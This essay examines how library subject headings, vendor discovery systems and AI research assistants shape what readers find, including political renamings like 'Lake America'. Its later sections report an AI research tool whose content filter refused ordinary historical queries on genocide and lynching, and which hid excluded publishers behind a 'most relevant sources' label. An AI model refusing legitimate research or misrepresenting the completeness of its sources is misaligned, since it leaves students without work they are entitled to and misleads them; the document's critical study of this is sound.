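*Tyranny of Distance* (McKay, Buchanan and Chang, 2015) examined loan records from six academic libraries in Ohio. Earlier work had shown that when someone borrowed a book, the five books on either side of it were more likely than others to be borrowed too. This looks like browsing, but readers might also have found both books in one search. McKay and colleagues built a search index from the books' titles and looked for pairs that appeared together in the top ten results. At Cedarville, closeness on the shelf was the better explanation for 333 loans, and search was the better explanation for 189. Closeness on the shelf was the better explanation more often than search in the other five libraries too.

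The test slightly understates what search can find, because the index had only titles. If headings supply a quarter or more of the results in a real catalog, a search there would have brought up more of those pairs. The records also didn't identify borrowers, so two students with the same assignment could have borrowed neighboring books. An older study that McKay and colleagues cite avoids this problem. In 1993, Hancock-Beaulieu reported that more than half of the readers who located a book they had looked up also borrowed at least one other.

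*The highs and lows of physical browsing* (Broadbent, 2020) provides better evidence that position itself matters. It compared just over two years of use for about 21,000 books in a large academic library. People who browsed chose books at eye level significantly more often and books on the bottom shelf significantly less often. Call numbers determine the order of the books, but a book's shelf height depends largely on how many books fit on the shelves before it, so browsers chose the bottom-shelf books less often without anyone having intended it.

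There is less evidence that headings change borrowing. In *Enhancing Access to E-books*, Harker and Sassen (2015) review nine studies of whether fuller catalog records lead to more loans, and most found that they do. But these studies are mainly about tables of contents and summaries. In a 1991 experiment, Knutson added both headings and contents notes to one group of records, but he divided only 291 records among three groups. Harker and Sassen report that contents notes alone made no difference, and give no result for the group with headings. In their own data on 76,467 e-books, readers had used 28% of those with a table of contents or a summary and 14% of the rest, though the books with fuller records also tended to be newer.

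These researchers counted search results, articles on a list and loans, but none of them asked what readers went on to cite or believe. Hider notes that a scholar who misses an article in the index may still find it in another article's references. A borrowed book may also go back unread. Library researchers seem to have seldom tested whether readers believe the sources they find, which experiments on AI summaries have begun to measure directly.

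## Who has decided the headings, and what happened when politicians intervened?

In the studies of keyword searching, subject headings supplied a quarter or more of the results, so whoever approves the headings has some control over what readers find. One office at the Library of Congress, the Policy, Training, and Cooperative Programs Division, approves the headings in LCSH. Usually only catalogers take an interest in its work, but Congress or the president has done so at least three times since 2014. Each time, the division then moved much more slowly or much faster than usual.

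### The usual procedure

Before proposing a heading, a cataloger searches the list to make sure that no existing heading fits the work. The cataloger then looks up what other sources call the topic, because the work itself is seldom enough evidence, according to the Library of Congress. Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library's own catalogers could propose headings. Catalogers at other institutions now propose them through the Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO), which dates from about 1993.

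The division publishes each proposal on a monthly tentative list and takes comments by email for about a month. Anyone can comment, including lawmakers. Staff then accept the proposal, return it for revision or reject it. They publish the accepted headings in an approved list and explain in a summary of decisions why they turned down the others. They review thousands of proposals a year and accept most of them.

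Few of these are controversial. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cataloger who sees that "Boating with dogs" exists and asks for "Boating with cats". The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH* (2025) has entries for buttermints, Eurasian lynx and women sumo wrestlers, as well as "Trumpism". The cataloger Violet Fox (2026) writes in *Library of Congress*, a post on a blog for academic librarians, that the division "moves notoriously slowly". Fox says a revision usually takes a few months, and a complicated one takes six months or longer.

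Catalogers outside the Library can propose headings and comment on them, but they can't vote. Bailund and colleagues reviewed the rejections from July 2005 to December 2024 and found many that appealed to neutrality. In 2024, for example, a group of catalogers proposed "White flight", citing a book with that title and three reference works. The division replied that LCSH had no pattern for combining a migration with the social reason for it, and that starting one would go against its preference for neutral terms. Other catalogers pointed out that LCSH already had "Amenity migration", but the division didn't change its decision. Because the division had published its reasoning, people could show that its argument about patterns was wrong.

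Comments that arrive before a decision can have more effect. In November 2024 the division listed a proposal to rename "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" as "Gender-critical feminism", the name its adherents prefer. More than 300 people sent emails against the change, and the division mentioned them when it rejected the proposal. Counting emails is a poor way to name a subject, and another campaign could use the same method for the opposite purpose.

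### How the choice reaches other libraries

The Library of Congress is a major source of catalog records for other libraries, and the records come with headings already attached. John Mark Ockerbloom, who runs the Online Books Page catalog, explains on his blog, Everybody's Libraries, that shared headings save libraries the work of keeping their own lists and let them divide up the cataloging and search each other's collections. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) keeps its own copies of the Library's heading records, which are essentially the same as the originals.

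Many libraries also use software or a vendor to update their headings automatically, so a new Library of Congress heading can appear in a town library's catalog without anyone there choosing it. The Library of Congress maintains the list mainly for its own needs, and the library's main users are members of Congress, but thousands of other libraries depend on the list.

### "Illegal aliens"

In 2014 Óscar Rubén Cornejo Cásares, Melissa Padilla and other students at Dartmouth College asked its library to stop using the heading "Illegal aliens" and wanted "undocumented" in place of "illegal". The librarian John DeSantis helped them submit five proposals through SACO that June, as George, Grant and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes*. The Library of Congress rejected the proposals in December. It called "Illegal aliens" "an inherently legal heading" and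 preferred to keep the legal term.

The campaign continued, and in January 2016 the council of the American Library Association (ALA) voted almost unanimously for "Undocumented immigrants". In March the Library announced that it would cancel "Illegal aliens" and replace it with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", which catalogers could assign together. The students had asked for different wording, but they had got the Library to agree to drop the old heading through the usual procedure.

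Within weeks, Representative Diane Black of Tennessee introduced the Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act, which would have made the Library keep the old headings. The bill attracted 35 cosponsors, all from the majority party, according to C&RL News' *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in “immigration” imbroglio* (2016), but it never came to a vote. In the report on the bill that funds the Library, a House appropriations subcommittee also told it to keep, "to the extent practicable", headings that reflect the wording of title 8 of the US Code, which covers immigration. The presidents of ALA and its cataloging division objected that the Library had followed its normal process, and that "illegal" and "alien" had become pejorative when applied to people.

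Congress had a better claim to a say in the headings than its critics tended to admit, because it pays for the Library and a statute's wording is relevant to books about that statute. But most libraries that use LCSH don't belong to Congress, and their readers don't generally search using the terms in title 8.

The final text, from May 2017, dropped the subcommittee's instruction. It directed the Library to publish its procedure for changing headings, and to make that procedure transparent and open to input from stakeholders, "including those in the congressional community". The Library was also to consider several sources, including statutory language, reference works, websites and the titles in its collection. The text did not require the Library to keep "Illegal aliens", but the Library kept the heading for another four and a half years. As of early 2021, it had made no formal public statement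 about the heading since 2016. Bailund and colleagues also trace to this episode the manual's instruction to use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology", which the division later cited against "White flight".

The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) reports that the Library replaced the headings with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" on November 12, 2021. Some librarians complained that the Library had kept the word "illegal". The complaint is partly fair, since the Library had promised in 2016 to use "Unauthorized", but the new heading at least applies "illegal" to an act instead of a person.

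Some libraries had already made the change themselves. The Hennepin County library, where Sanford Berman worked, was using "Undocumented workers" as early as 1981. The California State University libraries changed what their readers saw in January 2020, the State University of New York (SUNY) followed that summer, and the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a group of 37 institutions, did so in January 2021.

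### "Gulf of Mexico" and "Denali"

In 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to change Denali back to Mount McKinley. The Library of Congress drew up a special list of 45 revisions to match. The list, *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2* (2025), is dated February 13 and gives February 18 as the deadline for comments. According to Fox, however, the Library didn't tell anyone about it until the morning of the deadline.

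News of the list spread quickly, but there was little time to comment. Lantrip (2025), a librarian at Pacific University in Oregon, wrote to colleagues at 1:29 that afternoon, 4:29 in Washington, warning that comments would close the same day. Fox notes that catalogers in earlier time zones abroad had no chance to respond.

The list was long because many other headings included the Gulf's name. The Library changed "Mexico, Gulf of" to "America, Gulf of" in "Bottlenose dolphin--Behavior--Mexico, Gulf of" and in the heading for the Gulf's campaigns in the Second World War. It also made "America, Gulf of" the broader term for the Bay of Campeche, which is in Mexico. The Library kept the old names as "see" references and put the changes into effect in mid-March.

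### "Lake Ontario"

The third case began when trade negotiations with Canada failed and Trump threatened to rename Lake Ontario, as Rogers (2026) reported in *Will the U.S. rename Lake Ontario 'Lake America?'* on August 26. He issued the executive order the next day. On August 28, Berman, then 92, wrote "DON'T DO IT" in a letter to the Library of Congress. By August 29, the new name was in the government's database of foreign place names, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026).

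The Library of Congress scheduled the proposal on September 3, announced on September 4 that it would take no comments, and approved the change on September 11. Its ordinary list for the same month, *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH* (2026), was open for comments until September 21.

The new heading is "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)". In the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2* (2026), it has "see" references from "Lake Ontario" and from many older names, including "Lac des Iroquois" and "Skanadario". The list also changed the headings for the lake's region and watershed, so the Golden Horseshoe, in the province of Ontario, now comes under "America, Lake, Region". A companion list, *Tentative Monthly List 09a* (2026), revised the Library's classification, also without comments.

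Two weeks later, on September 25, Library and Archives Canada announced that it had added "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" to Canadian Subject Headings, a list it maintains itself, and that its staff would stop assigning the American heading. In the notice, reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026), it gave as reasons that the lake lies largely within Canada and that Canadians know it by this name. The Canadian heading is identical to the one the Library of Congress had just dropped.

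By comparison, an outside library made an ordinary request to change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month". The proposal was on the list for May 2025, and the Library of Congress (2026) put it into effect a year later.

| Old heading | Proposed | Time for comments | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Illegal aliens" | June 2014, with different wording | Open-ended from May 2016 | November 2021 |
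| "Mexico, Gulf of" and "Denali, Mount" | February 2025 | Less than a day after notice | March 2025 |
| "African American History Month" | May 2025 | Until March 23, 2026 | May 2026 |
| "Ontario, Lake" | September 3, 2026 | None | September 11, 2026 |

### The Library's reason

In February 2025 the head of the division explained that the Library "defers to" the US Board on Geographic Names, the federal body that standardizes place names, and cited instruction sheet H 690 in the Library's manual. For Lake Ontario, the Library cited a 1947 law that provides for a central authority on names, so that federal departments don't duplicate each other's work.

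Matthew Haugen, a rare book cataloger at Columbia University, looked up the instruction sheet. It makes the Board's choice "preferred over any other name forms", except for places in New Zealand, but adds that catalogers "should also consult other standard authorities". Fox points out that LCSH already departs from the Board's choices several times, for example by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom", and concludes that the Library could have kept Lake Ontario.

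It probably could have, but on the choice of name the instruction sheet mostly supports the Library. Catalogers can consult other authorities and still end up with the name preferred under the sheet, and Fox accepted in 2025 that following the Board was standard practice. The stronger objection is to the procedure. A preference for the Board's names explains why the heading changed, but not why the Library gave people less than a day to comment in 2025 and no time at all in 2026. The 2026 decision is also hard to reconcile with Congress's 2017 request for a process that allows input from stakeholders.

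"Defers" is also a slightly odd word, because the Library of Congress is a permanent member of the Board, and one of its staff was vice chair of the Board's committee on domestic names in 2023. The Board's researchers ordinarily check local usage when it considers a name. They did this for a proposal to change Cascade Reservoir in Idaho to Lake Cascade, and the city council and county commissioners passed resolutions in support. The president's orders bypassed that kind of review, so the Library was deferring to a decision the Board hadn't made in its usual way. The Board's decisions "are not binding outside the Federal Government", according to its *BGN Getting Facts Straight*.

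The Library's reasons for hurrying are less clear. Fox called the 2025 changes "anticipatory obedience", the historian Timothy Snyder's term for doing what those in power seem to want before they demand it, and in 2026 suspected that the Library feared retribution. That may well be right, but it is an inference. Fox acknowledged in 2025 that nobody outside the Library knew whether members of Congress had quietly given it instructions.

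Some of the difference in speed has practical causes. Replacing one place name with another is fairly mechanical, whereas "Illegal aliens" became two headings, and someone had to decide which suited each book. The Library also put most SACO work on hold during 2025 while it moved to a new catalog system, which probably accounts for much of the delay to "Black History Month". The staff may also have thought that no comment would change the result. If so, announcing that there would be no comment period was at least more candid than setting a deadline hardly anyone could meet. But commenters also point out errors and conflicts with other headings, which is useful even when the main decision is settled.

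Bailund and colleagues blame the Library's attachment to neutrality for the 2025 changes. That seems mistaken, since the Library cited the Board as its reason, and a name that a president has just imposed isn't neutral in any ordinary sense. Their proposed remedy is better. They want the Library to reopen its monthly editorial meetings to outside catalogers, set up an external advisory group for LCSH and give outsiders more power over decisions. If many institutions were responsible for the list, a single government would find it harder to pressure them all.

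### Findability, respect and standardization

Ockerbloom wrote about Lake Ontario the day after the executive order, before the Library of Congress had acted, and listed three things a heading should provide. The first is findability, which means using words readers are likely to search for and recognize. The second is respect for readers and for the people connected with what the heading names. The third is standardization, because libraries that use the same headings can share records and work.

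The heading "Lake America" makes books harder to find because hardly anyone had ever called the lake that. The "see" reference from the old name helps only in catalogs that use it. Suppose a sailing book's record mentions the lake only in a subject heading. If the catalog matches only the words in that record, a search for "lake ontario" will no longer find the book, because the new heading contains "Ont." but not "Ontario".

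The name also fails on respect. Ockerbloom notes that Trump announced it explicitly to retaliate against Canada, which shares the lake, and that it ignores the wishes of the people who live around it. The only remaining reason to adopt it is standardization, which Ockerbloom didn't find strong enough. His software can already convert between his headings and the Library's, so his catalog will keep the name Lake Ontario.

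The three criteria give much the same result for the Gulf of Mexico. Findability is less clear for Denali, because many older books call the mountain McKinley and readers may know it by either name. Of the three places, Denali may have the worst result on respect. Berman called the change an "affront to Alaska's indigenous population", and the Library made it while also trying to improve its headings for Indigenous peoples.

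Respect was a reason to change the heading "Illegal aliens". Findability wasn't a strong reason either way, because readers use both "illegal" and "undocumented" and a catalog can refer them from one to the other. The main reason for other libraries to wait was standardization, which kept many of them using the heading for more than five years after the Library of Congress had decided to cancel it.

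Ockerbloom doesn't rank the criteria, and they can conflict. Findability alone would have kept "Eskimos" in the 1980s. Respect also depends on whose wishes count, a question Perreault asked Berman without getting an answer. Ockerbloom will keep "Lake Ontario" as long as most people use it and "there hasn't been a properly consultative process to change it". This condition makes it possible to object to "Lake America" without claiming that governments may never rename a lake.

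### What it costs to disagree

Catalogers could argue about these changes because the Library published them. The lists are free to read, but the one for May 2025 has well over a hundred entries, so a small library with one part-time cataloger will probably depend on people like Lantrip to pass on anything important. That can work when libraries have a month to respond.

The changes are also easy to trace. The record for the lake includes a note that the heading changed in September 2026 and keeps the former heading as a reference, so a library that dislikes the new name can find the affected books and restore the old heading. However, a library whose vendor updates headings automatically may not notice the change.

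Most of the work is in maintaining a term that differs from the official one. George and colleagues surveyed libraries about the heading "Illegal aliens" in the fall of 2019, received 40 responses and described three main methods. A library can add its own heading next to the official one, which is quick and stays in place when a new version of the record arrives, but leaves the offensive term on display. It can replace the official heading, which a small library can do by hand, but then somebody has to check every new record, and a vendor's automatic updates may undo the change. Or it can leave the records alone and change only what readers see. This is probably the best method, but it needs suitable software, and about a quarter of the respondents had no discovery system, the software that searches a library's catalog and licensed articles together.

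Some libraries forgot to replace "Children of illegal aliens" because it wasn't near "Illegal aliens" in the alphabet. Others discovered that catalogers had been assigning "Aliens" to books about extraterrestrials, so replacing that heading would have labeled them as books about noncitizens.

Few respondents regretted the effort. When asked what they would do differently, they most often said "nothing", followed by acting sooner. Of the 34 who described reactions to the change, 26 had received only positive comments, mainly from staff or administrators. But George and colleagues recruited volunteers through email lists and approached libraries that they knew had made the change, so their results don't show how many libraries wanted a different term but couldn't adopt one.

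Cooperation reduces the work of changing headings. The Orbis Cascade Alliance adapted rules that California State had already written, so its members didn't each have to write their own. The change still took effect almost two years after catalogers first raised the matter in March 2019. Adopting Canada's heading for Lake Ontario is even less work for a small library, which can download the file free every quarter. But Library and Archives Canada's notice covers only the headings its staff assign from now on, and a library that copies records from the United States will keep receiving "America, Lake". Unless someone corrects those records, the library's books on the lake will end up under two names.

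Abandoning LCSH altogether is much harder. *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values*, a 2026 Code4Lib conference talk, describes a small library that considered the Getty's Art and Architecture Thesaurus, Homosaurus and Wikidata as alternatives for the digital repository it was building. The Getty thesaurus is for art and Homosaurus is for LGBTQ+ topics, so neither would help much with a heading for a lake.

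Even a large library system can't change every heading its readers see. SUNY's new rules replaced "Illegal aliens" in the records its libraries managed, but not in the Central Discovery Index, a collection of records, mostly for e-books and electronic journals, that the software company Ex Libris supplies. A student could find "Undocumented immigrants" on a printed book and "Illegal aliens" on an e-book in the same search, and SUNY's catalogers couldn't fix the mismatch.

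## What happened when libraries bought search algorithms from vendors?

A discovery system combines an index with the search box and results page that readers use. The Central Discovery Index, where SUNY's catalogers couldn't replace "Illegal aliens", is one such index. Ex Libris's *Search smarter, unlock knowledge* calls discovery systems "the entry point to your library's collection", and in many academic libraries they are. Readers there start at the vendor's search box, and the local catalog is one of several sources it searches.

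Libraries bought these systems because their catalogs didn't cover the articles in their subscription databases, so students had to search each database separately. In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?* (2026), the librarian Aaron Tay describes two earlier "discovery wars" over this problem. One was over federated search, which sends a query to many databases at once and merges the results. The other was over central indexes, which vendors build in advance from publishers' records.

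Summon, now an Ex Libris product, went on sale in 2009 as one of the first systems with a central index. According to Matthew Reidsma's *Masked by Trust* (2019), a vice president of the company that then sold it said it was aimed "squarely at Google as the competitor". Reidsma is a librarian at Summon's first customer, Grand Valley State University in Michigan.

### What the vendors took over

Reidsma counts four main library search systems: Summon and Primo from Ex Libris, WorldCat Discovery from OCLC, and EBSCO Discovery Service. The vendors decide what goes into each index, and most of them have a commercial interest in that choice because they also sell articles. For years, EBSCO kept its complete records out of the index behind Summon and Primo, so a library that subscribed to an EBSCO database could still have trouble finding its contents through either system.

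Vendors also decide how to rank results and what searches to suggest, and they don't publish their ranking formulas. When Reidsma typed "asians are" into EBSCO's system in 2018, its only suggestion was "asians are good at math".

Most libraries had long copied their catalog headings from the Library of Congress, but they could look up those headings and change them. A library can't do either with a vendor's ranking formula it has never seen. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, calls the switch to vendors' algorithms a "fundamental transfer of intellectual control" away from local libraries, which it says used to choose headings and cross-references to suit their own communities. That description makes the old catalogs sound more local than they were.

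Libraries did keep some control. Grand Valley usually hears about changes to Summon six months to a year ahead, and can often turn new features off. The library's readers are unlikely to know any of this. In its usability tests, many didn't realize that outside companies made the software, so they would naturally assume its suggestions came from the library.

### Testing the Topic Explorer

In the fall of 2015, Reidsma's colleague Jeffrey Daniels searched Summon for "stress in the workplace". The ordinary results were good, but the Topic Explorer, a panel beside them that introduces the subject with a single reference article, showed Wikipedia's "Women in the workforce".

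A controlled vocabulary would have prevented this. LCSH has a "see" reference from "Stress in the workplace" to "Job stress", so the right subject was on a list that any vendor could use. Ex Libris blocked the panel for that search but didn't look into why the software had made the connection. Reidsma suspected there were other connections like it.

Reidsma added a small script to Grand Valley's copy of Summon. Whenever a search brought up a Topic Explorer article, the script saved the search terms and the article's title, source and text. It collected 15,000 searches in two months, and he had time to check the first 8,000 by hand. He was lenient, counting "Fetus" as a correct match for "fetal tissue research". Even so, 7% of the articles, or about 560, were on the wrong subject.

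Many of the errors fell into recognizable types.

| Type of error | Search | Article shown |
|---|---|---|
| A subject mistaken for a title | "skin to skin contact" | An Australian pop song, "Skin to Skin" |
| The wrong title | "journal of aquatic sciences" | *British Journal of Psychiatry* |
| The wrong subject | "united states healthcare system" | "United States patent law" |
| A wrong subject that implies a judgment | "rape in united states" | "Hearsay in United States law" |

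Reidsma was most concerned about the last type, which he called bias. A search about rape in the United States brought up an article on hearsay, which is secondhand testimony that courts often exclude, so the panel seemed to suggest that reports of rape were unreliable. The article doesn't contain the word "rape." Summon had probably matched "in United States" in the title, since Reidsma found that many errors followed similar patterns. A search for "mental illness" brought up *The Myth of Mental Illness*, a controversial book by the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, although Wikipedia has a long general article on mental disorders. A student who saw only the panel could conclude that mental illness was a myth.

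The 7% is an error rate, and Reidsma gives no separate rate for bias. Some of his examples of bias are hard to accept. One is a search for "pollution levels in the usa" that brought up "Education in the United States", which looks like just a bad match. LibParlor's *Book Review* is favorable overall but finds the study's methods "somewhat unclear". Only one person judged the articles, though Reidsma published the 8,000 searches so that others could check them.

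Reidsma later tested Primo, WorldCat Discovery and EBSCO's system with searches that had already gone wrong in Summon. He found more errors, but searches chosen this way can't show which system is worst. Primo and WorldCat Discovery had fewer problems, which he attributes to their not having a panel that picks one article. That seems right, because a bad result shown on its own looks more like the answer than one in a list of 20.

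Ex Libris mostly responded by blocking the results that people complained about. Reidsma (2017) went through the hearsay example and others in *Algorithms*, a set of slides for a meeting with the vendor's staff. In November 2018, more than two and a half years after he first sent Ex Libris his findings, "mental illness" still brought up the Szasz book. The company did improve some results, and by February 2019 searches for "african history" no longer brought up an article on African-American history. Reidsma thought EBSCO did better because its staff went back to the method that produced the suggestions.

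Perreault's complaint about correcting headings one at a time applies even more to blocking individual searches. Blocking a search doesn't help a reader who words the same question differently, whereas a corrected heading helps everyone who looks under it.

### An assistant that wouldn't search

Ex Libris released an AI tool called Research Assistant for Primo in September 2024. *Summon Research Assistant is now live* (Ex Libris, 2025) announced the Summon version the following March. *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant* (Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler, 2025) reports that by late 2025 more than 600 institutions had the tool and users ran over 90,000 searches a week. That is only about 150 a week per institution, so most readers were probably still using the ordinary search. But the company also planned to let readers type questions in everyday language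 into Primo's main search bar.

The tool is a form of RAG, and Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* describes its steps. A language model from OpenAI turns the reader's question into several versions of a search, joined by "OR". The software runs that search in the Central Discovery Index and takes up to 30 top results. It then reranks them by how close their meaning is to the question and keeps five. The model summarizes those five from their abstracts, with references.

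Within a week of the Summon release, librarians on an email list reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced an error. Both phrases refer to the 1921 attack in which a white mob destroyed a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Jay Singley, who works in a public high school library in North Carolina, then tried other subjects in a test version of Summon that students couldn't see, using an approach modeled on Reidsma's. Singley's *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* lists 13 more searches that failed in March and April 2025, including "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "History of genocides", "lynching", "lynching in the united states" and "covid data".

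The error message that gives Singley's post its title has another cause as well. Ex Libris' instructions for Primo require a question to have at least two words and ten characters, and a shorter one gets the same message. If Summon had that rule in the spring of 2025, it would account for five of the 15 failures: "lynching", "covid", "COVID-19", "Gaza war" and "january 6". It wouldn't account for the other ten, such as "Lynching in the united states", which are long enough.

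Singley also asked about *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Searches for most of its directors returned the error, and a search for one director returned an answer that included a guess about the film's subject. Singley couldn't tell whether something had blocked the searches or the index had little on the film.

### Whose filter was it?

Ex Libris told librarians that the errors came from "safeguard policies enforced by our AI service provider" and weren't controlled by Primo or Summon. It advised them to try other search terms, such as "tulsa black wall street", which it said would bring up material on the riots.

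The advice would help only a reader who already knew that people called the district Black Wall Street. It also casts doubt on the safeguard, because if a different phrase leads to the same material, the system was probably reacting to the words of the question and not to anything dangerous in the sources. According to Singley, the company didn't fully answer when librarians asked who the provider was, what its policies were and which subjects it blocked.

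The student's access to the index depended on several organizations. The library had chosen to turn the tool on but had no setting to control the filter. Ex Libris had designed the tool's steps and the instructions to the model. The model ran on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models and adds its own content filter. In a July 2025 analysis quoted in *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, Tay traced the errors to Azure's filter, after first assuming that the model was refusing. Tay thought such filters were designed for companies worried about what a chatbot might say, and so would err heavily on the side of caution.

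Clarivate, the parent company of Ex Libris, later described the filtering in *Guardrails for Responsible AI*. Model makers and cloud providers both check the user's question and the model's draft reply, and either check can stop the process. Research Assistant sends the question to the model before it searches, so a filter that rejects the question also prevents the search. The index still contained books and articles on lynching, but Research Assistant had not searched for them.

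Clarivate admitted that such filters can block legitimate research on subjects like war crimes, but considered them essential because people could otherwise use the tools to get harmful material, such as instructions for building weapons. It called the difficulty industry-wide and said it was setting up a working group. It said its original settings had suited "initial needs" when it introduced its AI tools in May 2024, but the filters proved oversensitive as more people used them. According to Clarivate, it had therefore changed the settings, and searches on genocide and civil rights history now worked.

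Some filtering is reasonable, since people will try to misuse any chatbot they can reach, but Clarivate's account of its settings isn't convincing. Genocide was an ordinary subject for a history student in May 2024, and a test with a few dozen essay topics would have exposed the problem. Clarivate also points out that its instructions keep the model to scholarly sources, which greatly reduces the risk of harmful answers, but that is a reason to have used a looser filter from the start.

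The change of settings also undercuts Ex Libris' first reply, because it shows that the company that owned Primo and Summon could adjust the filter, even if the products themselves didn't control it. The librarian who quoted Tay found that EBSCO's AI search, the citation tool Scite and even ProQuest One Business, another Clarivate product, didn't block these subjects. Microsoft's own Copilot Chat didn't block them either.

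Clarivate acted quickly by library standards. On September 8, about six months after the first complaints, *When AI Shadowbans Research* (McKissock, 2025) reported that the new settings had solved the problem. The Library of Congress took more than seven years to replace the subject heading "Illegal aliens", but it published its reasons for rejecting the students' proposal, and anyone could dispute them. Clarivate's post names only broad categories that such filters target, such as violence, self-harm and hateful conduct. It gives neither the old settings nor the new ones, so outsiders have to type in research questions to find out which ones the filter blocks.

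### Did the repair work?

On September 24, 2025, a library in Minnesota tried five searches and published the results in Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research*. "Genocide in Palestine", which had failed for Singley, now produced a summary. "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still produced errors, but "How many people have died of COVID 19?" and "War in Gaza" worked.

The two searches probably failed because they were too short, not because the filter was still blocking sensitive subjects. Both have eight characters, two short of the minimum, and "War in Gaza" has eleven, so the length rule alone explains all five results.

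Nobody seems to have published a similar retest in 2026, so the public evidence that the repair worked is still a handful of searches more than a year old. The model has also changed since then. Winona State listed it as GPT-4o mini, and Ex Libris now lists GPT-4.1 Mini. Librarians could repeat Singley's list in an afternoon if they made every question long enough.

### An error message and an empty shelf

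Singley was almost certain that a student who got the error for "Tulsa race massacre" would change topics and probably not tell anyone. To that student, the message would mean "your topic is not worthy of pursuing". This is a librarian's prediction and not a finding, but it is believable because a high school student with a paper due has little reason to investigate a search tool.

An empty place on a shelf is easier to interpret. The books on either side show that the library takes the subject seriously. The missing book may be out on loan, and a librarian can check. Even a catalog search that finds nothing gives some information, because it did check the catalog for those words.

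The error message appears when no search has taken place, but a student could easily read it as a report on what the library has. The same message appears whether the subject is blocked or the question is two characters too short. A student asking about a blocked subject should use the ordinary search box, while a student whose question is too short should type a longer one. Ex Libris could easily have written separate messages and included a link to the ordinary search in the one for blocked questions.

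The message also appears under the library's name. A student who trusts the library has more reason to think the topic is the problem than someone refused by a commercial chatbot, who may blame the company.

### The missing publishers

A reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something has gone wrong. Research Assistant also leaves out whole publishers, and then the reader gets a fluent summary with five sources and no sign that anything is missing.

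According to Ex Libris' instructions, the tool doesn't use news, retracted papers, records without adequate abstracts, or most subscription indexes that aren't marked as free to search. It also uses nothing from Elsevier, JSTOR, DataCite or Condé Nast, even when their material reaches the index through another supplier. Another version of the list adds APA, presumably the American Psychological Association. Ex Libris says it will keep updating the list because some publishers are still discussing AI tools with their stakeholders, which suggests that publishers chose at least some of the exclusions.

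Ex Libris' sample questions include one about vitamin D deficiency, which the tool would answer without the journals of Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of medical research. Another is about modern views of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which the tool would answer without JSTOR, a standard archive of history and literature journals. The student's library may well pay for both Elsevier's journals and JSTOR.

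CARLI, a consortium of Illinois libraries, discussed the tool with its members and published the conclusions in *Primo VE Research Assistant*. It found that the limits were "not clear to users", and that the default label, "the 5 most relevant sources", could mislead people because the five are chosen from what remains after the exclusions. EBSCO's material is also missing, unless another supplier has provided the same records. Most of the 26 people who answered a survey afterwards thought the tool wasn't ready.

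Readers can recover some of the missing sources by clicking "View more results", which runs the same search in ordinary Primo and includes JSTOR and the other excluded publishers. CARLI's members liked that the button also shows the search terms the model chose, which librarians can check and students can learn from. But the summary doesn't change, and a student satisfied with it has no reason to click the button.

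What readers learn about the gaps depends largely on their library. Charles Sturt University in Australia warns that answers may leave out textbooks the library has bought, and tells students to search Primo directly for those. At American University, *What is AU Library's AI Search Assistant?* describes a similar tool in Ray and tells users not to worry about license restrictions because "all allowed content is already included". Few readers would guess from this that a major publisher could be missing, though the statement may be true. Libraries can reword the label above the five sources, and "five sources from the publishers this tool can use" would be more honest.

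Vendors may soon lose some of this control. Tay connected several academic search tools to an AI model and let the model choose among them. For the same request, it sometimes chose Scite, sometimes Consensus and sometimes both, but it consistently ignored Primo, even when Primo was the most logical choice. This was one person's informal trial with a homemade connection to Primo, so the cause may have been as minor as how Tay described Primo to the model. But if a model never searches Primo, its answer leaves out everything in the library's index, and the reader gets no error message.

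## By what steps does an answer engine choose its sources?

An AI system can lose a source in other ways besides ignoring Primo. An answer engine decides whether to search, rewords the question, looks in an index, matches documents to the question, merges and reorders the results, fits a few of them into the model's input, writes the answer and attaches citations. Google and OpenAI explain the early steps to website owners and users but say much less about matching and ranking. The clearest descriptions of those two steps come from search engineers and libraries.

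### Whether to search

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question would benefit from current information. When it doesn't search, no web page can be a source, and the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

Answer engines may often answer without searching. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, took 80 requests from real conversations with AI systems and found search queries from ChatGPT for only 20 of them. ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial requests, where people wanted to buy something, but for only two of the 55 informational ones, where they wanted to learn something. That gap is too wide to put down to chance, but the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the sample is small and Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers.

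Google always runs a search and decides only whether to put an AI Overview above the results. Grossman, Liu and colleagues tested 11,500 queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Overviews appeared for 51.5% of queries from a representative set of real searches. They appeared for 94.6% of complex questions from a Reddit forum and 17.4% of shopping keywords, roughly the reverse of Tannenbaum's pattern for ChatGPT. Only 8.1% of trending topics produced an overview, possibly because Google holds overviews back while sources still disagree.

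### Rewriting the question

In an example from OpenAI, a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. The software might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After looking at the results, it might search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names one particular drug. A page about a competing drug is unlikely to match the second query, although it would answer the researcher's question just as well.

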